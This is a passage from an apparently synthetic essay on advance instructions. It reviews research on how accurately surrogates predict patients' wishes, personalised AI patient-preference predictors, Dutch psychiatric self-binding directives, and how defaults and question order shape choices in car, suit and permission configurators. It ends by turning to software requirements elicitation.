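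Some smaller studies are more encouraging. The dementia review describes one with 50 patient-surrogate pairs, in which surrogates who had already discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate. However, families who talk about death may differ in other ways. In another study, with 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher.

Martins, Sousa and colleagues (2022), in *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, ran a trial with 58 patient-relative pairs in a Portuguese palliative care service. A doctor went through the directive with half of the pairs and talked to the others about symptoms. A month later, agreement between relatives' predictions and patients' answers had risen on eight of the 12 questions in the discussion group and on three in the other group. On resuscitation, it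 rose from 72% to 83% after discussion and fell from 66% to 62% without it. None of these changes was statistically significant, and the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The patients answered only once, before the discussion, and may have changed their minds since, so the trial shows how well relatives remembered those earlier answers.

### How much leeway patients want to give

Accuracy matters less if patients don't insist on it. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* (1992), Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway the surrogate and doctor should have to override that answer in the patient's best interests. Of the patients, 39% would give their surrogate no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete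 leeway. Two patients could therefore sign identical directives but want their surrogates to have very different amounts of freedom to override them.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *How Important Is ‘Accuracy’ of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, asked 503 people aged 50 or over about medical research rather than treatment. The participants read about four possible studies of people with dementia and said whether they would want to take part and how much leeway a close relative should have to go against that wish. Depending on the study, 57% to 71% would give at least some leeway, but no more than 16% would give complete leeway. People who wanted to take part were about twice as likely to give leeway as people who didn't (74–81% against 36–43%), so it seems to matter more to people that a relative follows their refusal than their consent.

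A patient's wish to give a relative leeway is itself an advance permission. A treatment instruction such as "No feeding tube" covers what may be done to the patient. Adding "My daughter may overrule this" lets the patient set who may decide and how strictly the instruction binds her, without having to foresee the illness. If the daughter has complete leeway and agrees to a feeding tube, she may have judged badly, but she hasn't gone beyond her authority. Nobody can work out the leeway from the treatment instruction, so someone has to ask about it separately. *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?* reports that Maryland began revising its form after the Terri Schiavo case, a long court fight over a woman's feeding tube, so that people could say whether to read their living will literally or leave room for the surrogate's judgment.

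People may also be better placed to decide how much leeway to give a relative than to choose treatments in advance. A man of 70 has probably never been on a breathing machine, but he has known his daughter for decades. Kim and colleagues assigned some participants to a day of lectures and discussion about dementia research, and those participants' willingness to give leeway held steady or rose.

However, Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only about 22% of patients still put their family's involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what they want. For many people, the wish to leave decisions to the family may depend on a mistaken belief about how well the family can guess. This is a reason to tell patients about the 68% figure before asking how much leeway they want to give. A patient who trusts his daughter to do what is best, regardless of what he would have chosen,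 has less reason to change his answer.

### Predicting a patient's choice by computer

If a one-sentence rule can match relatives, a better statistical model might beat them. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed such a model, the patient preference predictor, in 2014. Researchers would survey a large sample of people about their age, sex, religion, values and experiences, and about the treatments they would want in various illnesses. A doctor would then enter an unconscious patient's details and situation, and the model would estimate how likely the patient was to want each treatment. Shalowitz and his co-authors had already suggested that a model like this could inform relatives, replace them, or do whichever of the two the patient had chosen in advance.

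Critics objected that such a model would fail to respect the patient even when it predicted her choice correctly, because it relies on what similar people want and ignores her own reasons. Earp and colleagues designed their personalised predictor to meet this objection. They would take a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, and train it further on material by or about the patient, such as her emails, social media posts, health records, answers to questionnaires, and choices in games that make her trade one value against another. After she lost capacity, relatives could add what they knew about her.

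The model would estimate which treatment a patient would choose, how certain she was, how strongly she felt, and how she would want the decision made, including how involved her family should be. For S, it might indicate that she would want tube feeding to continue even if most women her age would not. Earp and colleagues would have the model support relatives at first, within existing law, and let people refuse it or exclude some of their data. These options matter because some patients may object to the method itself, for example to having their wishes inferred from old social media posts.

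The model could also show relatives its evidence. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 1990 email in which a man says he would never want to be kept alive in the condition of a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. Relatives could read the email and judge how much weight it deserves. It might deserve little, since it records what he felt on hearing bad news decades earlier.

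No one has yet shown that a language model can do this for medical decisions. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues were still working on a prototype. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest test. It used other machine-learning methods and survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three were better than the person's partner at predicting whether the person would want resuscitation after cardiac arrest, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

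This is evidence that a model can predict a person's wishes better than their partner can, but it covers only one question. If about 70% of participants wanted resuscitation, guessing "yes" for everyone would have been nearly as accurate.

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had acted as surrogates, 21 of whom supported using a model to predict a patient's preferences. The other five would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests rather than trying to predict the patient's choice. Many thought surrogates should determine how decisions are made, and some worried that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

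### A preference that may have changed

A predictor can learn what a patient used to want and still be wrong about what he would want now. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that this problem affects human predictors as well as AI. If the average from the living-will studies applied, even a model that reproduced every old answer would match only 71% of current preferences.

*Twin-2K-500*, a 2025 dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, shows a similar limit outside medicine. Language models imitating individual participants predicted their answers with about 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers. This implies that people matched their own earlier answers only about 82% of the time.

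Earp and colleagues reply that a predictor need not be perfect. In 2024 they wrote that it had only to be somewhat more accurate than relatives, who face the same changing preferences. The reply is correct as far as it goes, but instability also makes any advantage smaller. Suppose a model is right about a patient's old yes-or-no answers 80% of the time and his daughter is right 70% of the time. If 71% of those answers still hold, and his changes of mind are unrelated to their mistakes, then they match his current preferences this often:

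Model: 0.80 × 0.71 + 0.20 × 0.29 ≈ 63%

Daughter: 0.70 × 0.71 + 0.30 × 0.29 ≈ 58%

The second term in each line covers cases where the prediction was wrong about the old answer but the patient has since changed his mind. The model is still more accurate, but its lead has fallen from ten points to about four. The daughter could close that gap if she had spoken to him last month and the model had only his old emails. If she hadn't seen him for years, the model might have the more recent information.

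A smaller lead in accuracy over relatives makes the risks and effort of using a model harder to justify. Critics whom Earp and colleagues answer in 2026 point to data security, regulation, staff training and the time people would spend supplying information. Others argue that before anyone uses a model to challenge relatives or to settle a dispute like the one over S, it should clearly outperform them. Earp and colleagues concede that a large gain in accuracy would be the strongest case for their predictor. They add that a model no better than relatives could still reduce the burden on them. It could also help patients who have no one to speak for them, and here the reply is most convincing because the model would not be replacing a relative's judgment.

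None of this helps if the patient never had a preference about the treatment. A model trained on forms like those in Halpern's experiment would partly learn which boxes the hospital had pre-marked. Greater accuracy would then be a poor reason to prefer the model to his daughter. If he gave her leeway, that would be a good reason to let her decide.

Some commentators suggest using the predictor earlier, to draft a directive that the patient can correct while still competent. This avoids guessing after it is too late to ask, and the patient might catch some of the predictor's mistakes. But because the form would already be filled in, he might leave the answers unchanged.

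## Psychiatric self-binding directives: rules meant to overrule a later choice

A Ulysses contract is a document in which a psychiatric patient asks doctors to treat her in a future crisis even if she refuses at the time. Many researchers now call it a self-binding directive. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* traces the term "Ulysses contract" to an episode in Homer's *Odyssey*. Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and ignore him if he begs for release.

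A psychiatric self-binding directive is a form of precommitment, which means binding one's later self to a decision made now, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. Unlike most patients whose doctors consult a living will, a patient with a self-binding directive can still speak and may be demanding to go home. She wrote the directive so that doctors would treat her anyway.

These directives suit people with bipolar disorder or recurrent psychosis, who may be well for long periods between crises. During a manic episode, a person may spend a lot of money and refuse all help. The law usually allows compulsory treatment only when there is a risk of significant harm to health. But social and financial damage often comes earlier (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023), and patients regret it afterwards.

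### How a directive works under Dutch law

The Netherlands has allowed self-binding directives since 2008, and a law on compulsory mental health care has governed them since January 2020. Few other countries have anything similar. German law doesn't let patients set their own conditions for compulsory treatment, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023). In England and Wales a patient can ask in advance for an assessment, but two doctors and a specialist social worker must still agree that she needs to be in hospital.

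Suppose a Dutch teacher has had four manic episodes. In the last one she barely slept, emptied the family savings account and refused treatment for weeks. She is now well and wants doctors to step in sooner next time. The Dutch government's *Geconsolideerde tekst wetsvoorstel*, which combines the act with proposed amendments, requires her to be at least 16, able to weigh her own interests, and to write a self-binding directive with the clinician responsible for her care. The directive must describe the circumstances that call for compulsory care, the kinds of care doctors may then use and for how long, and the circumstances in which they must stop. It must also state how long it remains valid and which relatives or friends to contact. An independent doctor or other approved expert must certify that she is capable of making the decision. She and her clinician sign the directive, as does the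 medical director, a psychiatrist who oversees compulsory care at the institution.

She can change or withdraw the directive only by going through the same steps. This stops her from cancelling it during an episode, but it also means she needs several professionals' help to cancel it if she changes her mind while well.

Suppose a patient wrote in her directive that doctors should act if she sleeps less than four hours a night for three nights and starts making large purchases. Eight months later, her partner notices both signs and phones the clinic. Neither he nor her clinician can order treatment. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) describes the usual route to compulsory care, in which an independent psychiatrist examines the patient and the public prosecutor asks a judge for an order.

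According to the Dutch government's memorandum on the proposed amendments, the judge checks that the circumstances in the directive have come about, that the care it lists can avert the harm, and that the case meets the general legal criteria for compulsory care. Under those criteria, her disorder must be causing serious harm, which can include financial harm, or a substantial risk of it. Treatment must also be proportionate and likely to work, with no voluntary or milder alternative. If the judge agrees, doctors may use the measures she listed, even though she now refuses them. These can include admitting her, medicating her, putting her in seclusion, or restricting her visitors and phone use.

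If the judge must apply the general criteria anyway, the teacher's directive can't lower the threshold for treatment. That removes what many supporters value in directives, which is that they allow treatment before a patient would otherwise qualify for it. Her directive may still help, because the criteria require only a substantial risk, and her account of what followed the last run of sleepless nights is good evidence of risk.

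Dutch law also treats requests and refusals differently. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that a patient can use a directive to request compulsory treatment, but doctors can override her advance refusal once she meets the criteria for compulsory care. So her earlier decision prevails over her later one mainly when the earlier one favours treatment.

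### What people with bipolar disorder think

In 2017, 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed an online survey sent out by the charity Bipolar UK. One question was whether it was a good idea for people to have their advance care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of the respondents, 77% said it definitely or probably was, 13% were neutral and 10% said it was not. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed the reasons that 565 of them gave. In this smaller group 82% were in favour, but neutral respondents were much less likely to give reasons, so 77% is the better measure of support.

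Of the 463 supporters who gave reasons, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote that they want to die when depressed but not when well. Only 13% mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk, although academic defences of directives usually rely on these benefits. Another supporter already had such an arrangement and felt that it gave power back to them: "I give mental health staff permission to section me if needed." (To section someone is to detain them under mental health law.)

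About half of the 65 opponents raised practical problems, such as a plan that no longer reflects what the patient wants. Two in five thought their judgement when unwell could still be valid, and the same share thought overruling it would be disrespectful or violate their rights. One opponent enjoyed being manic, got important things done while manic, and expected a psychiatrist to press for a directive that covered mania as well as depression.

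Fewer than 6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, and the respondents were mostly white, female and well educated. The question also began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. More importantly, it didn't mention compulsory treatment. A care plan could also be used to refuse treatment, and a few opponents feared that such a plan might prevent doctors from giving a very ill patient the care she needed. The 77% therefore measures support for following the earlier decision over the later one, whatever the earlier decision was.

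Many supporters knew what compulsory treatment is like. Of the supporters who gave reasons, 36% had been detained at least once, compared with 25% of opponents. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier analysis of the same survey, also found that interest in self-binding was associated with having had compulsory treatment and with trusting mental health services.

These answers are awkward for the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. It wants to abolish involuntary treatment, but it also says all disabled people have the right to plan ahead. Gergel and colleagues point out that many patients want to use that right to arrange their own involuntary treatment.

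### Few directives, and little evidence on outcomes

Dutch patients rarely write these directives, and doctors rarely act on them. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, an interview study with the same title as the three-country comparison, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) found only seven patients with a directive to interview. They also interviewed 13 professionals and a policy expert.

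Some of the reported failures of self-binding directives resemble those of living wills. One patient had asked for medication as soon as she entered hospital, but the ward didn't learn of her directive for a week. Other failures occur because it is hard to tell when a directive's trigger has been met. A patient whose directive allowed for "a bit of excitement" said it was hard to tell when normal high spirits became the start of mania. Another patient's sister warned the clinic that things were going wrong, but the staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right.

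Even when everyone agrees, the courts may be too slow. A nurse practitioner expected an order within three days and didn't get one. Scholten and colleagues write that authorisation can take more than four weeks, while a crisis can develop in days. According to the government's memorandum, the act doesn't fully spell out the procedure, so professionals apply for an ordinary order or an emergency measure to be safe.

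The Dutch government's *Voorstel van wet*, a bill put out for consultation in 2025, would create a faster route. Once the prosecutor has applied to the judge, clinicians could begin the care listed in the application while they wait for a ruling, which would be due within three working days. This would help the teacher, but it would also let clinicians override her refusal before a judge had heard her side. *Choosing to limit choice* (2012), which discusses the earlier Dutch rules, argues that too much detailed regulation threatens the empowerment that directives are supposed to bring. But detailed procedures also protect a patient whose partner or doctor has misread the signs.

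There is little evidence on whether self-binding improves patients' lives. Scholten and colleagues cite research showing that psychiatric advance directives in general reduce involuntary admissions. But a directive that only states preferences may work by getting patient and doctor to talk, and a binding clause may add nothing. Some accounts in the Dutch interviews are encouraging. A psychologist said that starting medication late could double the length of one patient's stay, and the policy expert said that just having a directive gave some people enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily. But everyone van Melle and colleagues interviewed had either chosen to write a directive or worked with directives, so the interviews did not include people who had decided against one.

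One patient in that study said she learned more each time she fell ill and used what she learned to make her directive more specific. She could now list the medicines she tolerated and those she didn't. Philosophers were already debating whether such experience gives an earlier decision more authority.

### Which self should decide?

The best-known version of the dispute concerns dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He imagines that, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she became demented. Should doctors follow that document and let her die of a treatable infection?

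Dworkin thinks they should respect the document. He distinguishes people's experiential interests, in pleasure and comfort, from their critical interests, in living a life that is good by their own standards. Margo can no longer think about her life as a whole, but he thinks she still has an interest in it going the way she wanted. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own values, even when they choose badly. He therefore concludes that Margo's earlier self, who could still do this, should decide for her now that she can't.

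In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the law professor Rebecca Dresser replied that following the document would take from Margo a life she enjoys, for the sake of values she no longer holds. The earlier Margo was also guessing, since she couldn't know how dementia would feel before she had it. Dresser adds that many people don't have the settled life plan that Dworkin's argument requires. She thinks doctors should decide based on the patient's current interests.

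The two views mostly agree about the teacher. Dworkin would respect the directive because it protects her job, her family and her idea of how to live. Dresser's objections are weaker here than in Margo's case. The teacher has been manic four times, so she knows from experience what she is planning for, and she will probably recover within weeks or months and have to live with the debts. Treatment is therefore likely to serve her present interests too. Dresser's approach would still give more weight than Dworkin's to how frightening seclusion or a forced injection is at the time, whatever the teacher agreed to when she was well.

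Suppose a 22-year-old student has just been diagnosed with bipolar disorder after a severe depression. He has never been manic, but he remembers his uncle's episodes and writes the same directive as the teacher. Dutch law doesn't require him to have experienced mania first. For Dworkin, the directive's authority comes from the student's right to run his own life, so inexperience alone doesn't cancel it. Dresser would object that he is using his uncle's illness to predict his own. His highs may be mild, or may frighten him enough that he asks for help. Her view seems stronger here, because doctors can already use the ordinary law on compulsory care if he becomes dangerously ill. The directive would therefore make the most difference in milder cases, where his guess is least reliable. He could still limit it to a short period and revise it after a first episode.

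Neither view gives an earlier decision authority over someone who is still capable of deciding. *Consent in flux*, a paper on brain implants, discusses people who agree before a trial to have the device removed afterwards, and then want to keep it. It argues that a change of mind is not by itself a sign of lost capacity, and that the old preference should not automatically override a competent person's informed new one. This is a problem for self-binding directives because their main appeal is early treatment, and the earlier doctors step in, the more likely the patient can still make her own decisions.

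Some ethicists would therefore let directives take effect whether or not the patient has lost capacity. Most people in Gergel and colleagues' study seem to have assumed that doctors would wait until illness had impaired their judgement, and they described that change as clear. The Dutch patient who couldn't tell excitement from early mania suggests that it isn't always.

### Forecasting and binding

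A rule written in advance can forecast what the principal will want, so that the agent doesn't have to ask, or it can bind her, so that the agent follows it even when she wants something else. Most of a living will is a forecast, although Dworkin would give it authority even over a patient who has come to want something different. The teacher's directive is binding, and she wrote it because she expects to disagree with it later.

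Evidence that preferences shift counts against a forecast, but it can be the whole reason for a binding rule. The women in the natural-childbirth class, for example, changed their minds about anaesthesia only while they were in labour. As a forecast of what a woman will say in labour, a birth plan refusing anaesthesia would often be wrong. But a woman who has given birth before, asked for anaesthesia and regretted it might want the plan to bind her for exactly that reason. (Her midwife should still listen to her, because being in pain doesn't make someone incapable of deciding.)

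Not every change of mind supports a binding rule. The teacher has a good case for one because her change of mind is temporary, has happened before, comes with impaired judgement, and is one she regrets afterwards. A heart-failure patient who wants less aggressive treatment after learning his true prognosis has changed his mind for a good reason, and a binding rule would hold him to a mistaken earlier view. Binding rules also rely on predictions, in the teacher's case that the next episode will resemble the last, that the treatment will work, and that she will be glad of it later.

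The wording of a rule often doesn't show whether it is a forecast of what someone will want or a restraint on what they can choose later. Suppose the woman going to Lisbon sees the $430 direct flight and tells her assistant to book it, despite her $400 limit. If the limit was a forecast, the assistant should book the flight, because she has now said what she wants. If she set it because she always overspends when tired and asked the assistant to hold her to it, there is a case for waiting until morning. The Dutch act requires a patient to state her intention to be bound, prove her capacity, and specify a trigger, an end point and a period of validity. The traveler has done none of this for her flights, so the assistant should follow her latest instruction unless she has clearly asked to be held to the limit.

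## Suits and cars configured online: how defaults and question order change the order

Ordering a new car is easier than writing a psychiatric directive, which few people get much practice at. On the manufacturer's website, a buyer picks the engine, paint, upholstery and dozens of other features, sees what each costs, and can change anything before she orders. The factory then builds that car. Marketers call this mass customization, and they call the software that asks the questions a configurator. Like a living will or a $400 limit on flights, the finished list records in advance what someone wants, and other people act on it.

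If a buyer's tastes are settled, neither the order of the questions nor the preselected options should change what she chooses. She will want grey leather whether the website asks about it first or last. Researchers have varied both the order and the defaults for real customers, so these experiments avoid one weakness of the studies of imaginary jobs and microwave ovens, where little was at stake.

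### The order of the questions

*Order in Product Customization Decisions* (Levav, Heitmann and colleagues, 2010) reports three field experiments on custom-made suits and cars that varied only the order of the questions. Some customers started with the features that had the most options and ended with those that had the fewest, while others went in the opposite order. Customers who started with the most options were more likely to accept the firm's default.

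The order of the questions changed the design of the suits and both the design and the price of the cars. John Tierney reported in the *New York Times* in 2011 that car buyers chose among 56 interior colours, 25 combinations of engine and gearbox, 13 kinds of wheel rim and 4 gearshift knobs, and that the order of the questions changed the average price by more than €1,500. Standard economic models treat the value of a product as the sum of the values of its features, so under these models the order of the questions should not change the result.

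An earlier conference paper with the same title, *Order in Product Customization Decisions* (2008), explains the effect as mental depletion. It assumes that people work out how much they like an option when they see it, that this uses up a limited mental resource, and that they use it on each question as if that question were the last. A buyer who starts with 56 interior colours therefore has little left for later questions, and accepts the default gearshift knob although there are only four to compare. If she starts with the knobs instead, she still has plenty left when she reaches the colours.

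The idea of a limited resource came from research that compared self-control to a muscle that tires with use. Polman and Vohs (2016) cited the customization result as a sign of decision fatigue and called accepting the default a "hallmark" of it. But that same year, a replication of the self-control research in 23 laboratories, with more than 2,000 participants, found an effect close to zero. Vohs then led a test in 36 laboratories, published in 2021, with much the same result. The conference paper also cites "choice overload", the idea that too many options make people give up or look for the easiest choice. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, pooled 50 experiments on choice overload and found an average effect of virtually zero, though results varied a lot between experiments.

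The replications used short laboratory tasks, so configuring a car may still be tiring. But they remove the main reason to think tiredness explains the results. The effect of order on defaults holds whatever the explanation, because the researchers controlled the order and recorded what people chose. In *Digital Nudging towards Acceptance of Defaults in Product Configuration*, Figl, Zollitsch and Lehrer (2021) randomly assigned 596 people to different orders, and those who started with the longest menus again took more defaults. They also found the choices easier and were more satisfied, which is hard to explain if the long menus had worn them out. Figl and colleagues keep the depletion account and suggest that the easy questions at the end left a good impression.

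Another possibility is that short menus at the start make people more careful. *How does the order of choices affect consumer decisions?* (2012), a press release, describes later research by Levav, Nicholas Reinholtz and Claire Lin on people who shop for several things in one trip. People who began with a small set of options searched more thoroughly, and they kept doing so when the sets grew larger and in unrelated tasks. They were also less satisfied with their decisions. If car buyers behave the same way, those who start with four gearshift knobs get into the habit of looking for the best option, while those who start with 56 colours don't. This would explain both the defaults and the satisfaction ratings without assuming that a mental resource runs out, but the research measured how long people searched, not whether they took defaults.

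Order can matter even when there are only two questions. *The effect of decision order on purchase quantity decisions* (2010) found that shoppers buy more when they choose a flavour before a size than when they choose the size first. Tiredness is unlikely to explain this effect, which was smaller when shoppers explicitly considered putting off the decision.

### Starting from a full model or a bare one

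Configurators need defaults for parts a product can't do without, such as a bicycle's gear levers. Herrmann, Goldstein and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of default options on choice*, built a simulated configurator for racing bikes and varied which version of a part it preselected. Moving the default for a part such as the wheels from the cheapest version to the most expensive raised sales. The default also raised sales of the versions close to it in the range, so it influenced people who rejected it. Sales were highest when the default was between the middle and the top of the price range.

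A configurator can also start with every extra included and let the customer remove some, or start with a basic model and let her add them. Park, Jun and MacInnis compared the two methods in 2000 and found that people who removed extras ended up with more of them, and a higher price, than people who added them. They attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to weigh more than an equal gain. Removing heated seats feels like losing them, while adding them feels like losing money, and people seem to mind losing quality more than losing money.

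As with the pre-marked medical forms, customers may also keep a default to save effort or because they read it as advice. But those explanations don't cover every case. In one experiment, designed to rule out inattention, effort, loss aversion and implied advice, people divided money between themselves and someone else on a screen where one division was already selected, apparently by accident. Changing the preselected division changed the average gift by up to 17% of the money available.

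### How one default changes the next answer

A configurator asks a series of questions, and each answer can influence the next. Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults*, using an imaginary trip to Canada. All 2,391 participants chose between a three-star hotel in Montreal at $129 a night and a four-star one at $159. Most had first chosen a hotel in Toronto, where the better hotel cost either $5 or $150 more.

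| Toronto choice made beforehand | Chose the $159 hotel in Montreal, no default in Toronto | Chose the $159 hotel in Montreal, default in Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Better hotel cost $5 more | 38% | 45% |
| Better hotel cost $150 more | 67% | 61% |
| None | 46% | – |

A hotel with an extra star in Montreal always cost $30 more. That looked expensive after a $5 upgrade in Toronto and cheap after a $150 one, and the share of people willing to pay it ranged from 38% to 67%. The effect was weaker when the website preselected the Toronto hotel that most people wanted. Nearly everyone picked that hotel either way, so the default changed the Montreal choice without changing the Toronto one. Donkers and colleagues think that people who accept a default compare the options less closely, so the comparison has less influence on their next choice.

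In a second experiment, 1,589 people chose a hotel and a rental car. Of those who chose the car first, 32% took the luxury model. Of those who chose the hotel first, nearly all took the better hotel, and 45% then took the luxury car, as if they now saw themselves as people who pay for quality. When the website had preselected the better hotel and labelled it "Recommended for you!", only 33% took the luxury car.

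Donkers and colleagues then tested defaults for 49 weeks on the live website of a premium car manufacturer, where the average configured car cost about €58,000. Customers who agreed to try a new version of the configurator saw one of four randomly assigned sets of defaults. Everyone else used the standard version, which had no defaults. The table compares the prices of cars configured on the new and standard versions, after adjusting for body style, engine and transmission.

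| Preselected options | Cars | Change on features with a default | Change on other features | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fabric, business package | 308 | +€260 | −€286 | −€25 |
| Better fabric, 18-inch rims, multifunction steering wheel, business package | 291 | +€627 | +€394 | +€1,021 |
| Leather, 19-inch rims, multifunction steering wheel, memory seats | 254 | +€936 | −€679 | +€256 |
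| Better leather, 19-inch rims, multifunction steering wheel, memory seats, business package | 270 | +€1,202 | −€640 | +€561 |

Every set of defaults raised spending on the features it covered. With the two most luxurious sets, customers offset more than half of that increase by spending less on other features. Only the €1,021 total is clearly different from zero. Customers who volunteer to try a new website may also differ from those who don't. Random assignment allows a fair comparison among the four sets, but the groups are too small to be sure that the second set earned more than the fourth.

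The savings elsewhere may not mean that tastes are unsettled. The configurator always showed the running total, and a buyer with a firm budget of €58,000 who accepts an expensive steering wheel has to economize on something else. Her view of how much to spend is stable, and the default has only changed what she spends it on. The hotel experiment is harder to explain this way. Someone with a settled view of a $30 upgrade has no reason to change it after seeing the prices in Toronto, unless she takes them as information about what hotels in Canada charge.

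### How large are default effects?

When a European railway began including seat reservations with tickets unless customers unticked a box, the share of tickets with a reservation rose from 9% to 47%, according to Goldstein, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Nudge Your Customers Toward Better Choices*. Such cases are memorable partly because the effect is so large. *When and why defaults influence decisions*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues, gives a more typical figure. Across 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants, the average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. For a choice between two options, that is roughly the difference between 35% and 65% of people choosing one of them. This is a little less than the effect of the pre-marked boxes in Halpern's medical forms. The effects varied widely and tended to be larger for consumer choices than for environmental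 ones.

That average may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that work. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues reported an average effect of 0.43 for all kinds of nudges, meaning changes in presentation that steer people without removing any options. Maximilian Maier and colleagues re-analysed the data, corrected for publication bias, and put the average at 0.04, which is close to nothing. However, their figure averages defaults with reminders, labels and leaflets, and they accepted that some nudges may well work. Their result casts doubt on the 0.68 estimate, but it doesn't show that defaults have no effect.

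In the car study's statistical model, preselecting an option multiplied the odds that a customer would choose it by about 2.8. An option that 30% of customers would pick without a default would then attract about 54%. But when Donkers and colleagues asked 1,566 people to design an imaginary sofa, preselecting the more expensive frame had no detectable effect on the choice of frame (72% took it with the default and 74% without). It did make people less likely to pay for the better fabric afterwards, and the finished sofas cost $16 less on average. So we can't assume that every default changes the choice it is attached to by the same amount.

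### Who gains from being asked

*Testing the Value of Customization* (2009), by Nikolaus Franke, Peter Keinz and Christoph Steger, reports two studies in which people were willing to pay more for products fitted to their stated preferences than for standard products. If the form alone determined people's answers, a product built from those answers should be worth no more to them than a standard one. The result is therefore evidence, at least for consumer goods, against the strong claim that people have no preferences until someone asks.

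The benefit was larger for people who understood their own preferences better, could express them better and cared more about the product. A keen cyclist gains more from choosing her own gear levers than someone buying a first bicycle, whose purchase the default probably influences more. Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?* that many kinds of nudge have more effect on people who know less about the subject, are less comfortable with numbers or have lower socioeconomic status. These people therefore gain the most from a well-chosen default and lose the most from one that serves only the seller.

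Leaving out the default doesn't make a form neutral. Johnson, Shu and colleagues (2012) point out in *Beyond nudges* that something still happens if the person does nothing, and that the options have to appear in some order. They suggest running a trial without a default or time pressure, then preselecting the option most people choose. This is sensible for bicycles but less helpful for someone with unusual needs, such as a journalist who must keep her contacts private.

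### Permission forms

Suppose the woman going to Lisbon sets up her assistant with an online form. It asks which of her 40 apps the assistant may read, and then whether it may message her colleagues, cancel bookings, share her passport number and spend money without asking. If permissions work like car features, the long list of apps will make her more likely to leave the later boxes as they are, and those permissions could do her the most harm. She will also grant more if every box starts ticked than if she has to tick them herself. A $400 spending limit may look cautious if the previous question was about $2,000, but reckless if it was about $50.

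These are extrapolations from shopping. Permissions have no price, and people may take more care over their passport number than over wheel rims. Whoever runs the form could easily test whether question order affects permissions by showing different users the questions in different orders. If the answers to "may spend money without asking" change with the order, they are a poor basis for a standing rule.

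Asking about one item at a time has another drawback. People find it easier and more satisfying to specify a product feature by feature than to choose among complete products, partly because they make fewer explicit trade-offs, but they more often settle for middling options. Permissions can also be riskier together than apart. An assistant that may read her email and also message anyone can forward a confidential contract, a risk that no single question on the form covers. The form could instead show her two or three complete sets of permissions, with examples of what the assistant would do under each and how often it would interrupt her. One set would still come first or start out selected, as one permission mode does in a coding tool.

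Defaults also make the answers harder to learn from. Suppose the car figures carried over, so that 30% of people would grant a permission without a default but 54% leave it on when it is already ticked. Then only a little over half of those who leave it on would have granted it themselves. Ticking an empty box is much better evidence of what someone wants. An assistant that stored only the final settings would treat someone who chose to let it cancel bookings the same as someone who left the box ticked. If it also recorded whether each person had ticked the box themselves, it could go ahead for the first person and check with the second the first time a cancellation came up.

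## Software requirements: clients who learn what they want from the product

An organisation that commissions new software has to describe what it wants, often for a product unlike anything its staff have used, whereas a car buyer chooses from a list of options. Software engineers call each thing the client asks for a requirement, and they call finding out what the client wants requirements elicitation. An analyst interviews managers and future users, watches people work, reads the forms they fill in and runs workshops. The analyst then writes a specification, which should state what the software must do and leave the programmers to decide how.

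In the traditional "waterfall" model, the client approves a complete specification before anyone starts programming. This is attractive because changing a sentence takes almost no effort, while changing finished code can take months. A signed specification also protects both sides in a dispute, much as a standing rule protects an agent who followed it. But few projects run this way. Zelkowitz (1988) analysed 13 projects at NASA and found the waterfall model not very realistic in practice.

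### Building changes the specification

In 1982, William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* that nobody can finish a specification before implementation begins. Their example was a machine for sorting packages. Each package slides from a loading station down a branching set of pipes, and a two-way switch at each fork steers it towards the bin for its destination. The obvious specification is that every package must reach the right bin.

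Engineers who try to build the machine discover that it can't always send each package to the right bin. Packages slide at unpredictable speeds, so one sometimes catches up with the package in front. If the two are going to different bins, the switch may not have time to move between them, and the second package goes the wrong way. Someone has to decide how long to hold packages at the top, since a longer delay prevents mistakes but slows the sorting. They also have to decide whether a misrouted package may land in any bin, and whether the machine should report it. Nobody had reason to ask these questions when the rule was just "the right bin". Swartout and Balzer added that people can't foresee everything a specification implies, so building the machine also suggests improvements they then want.

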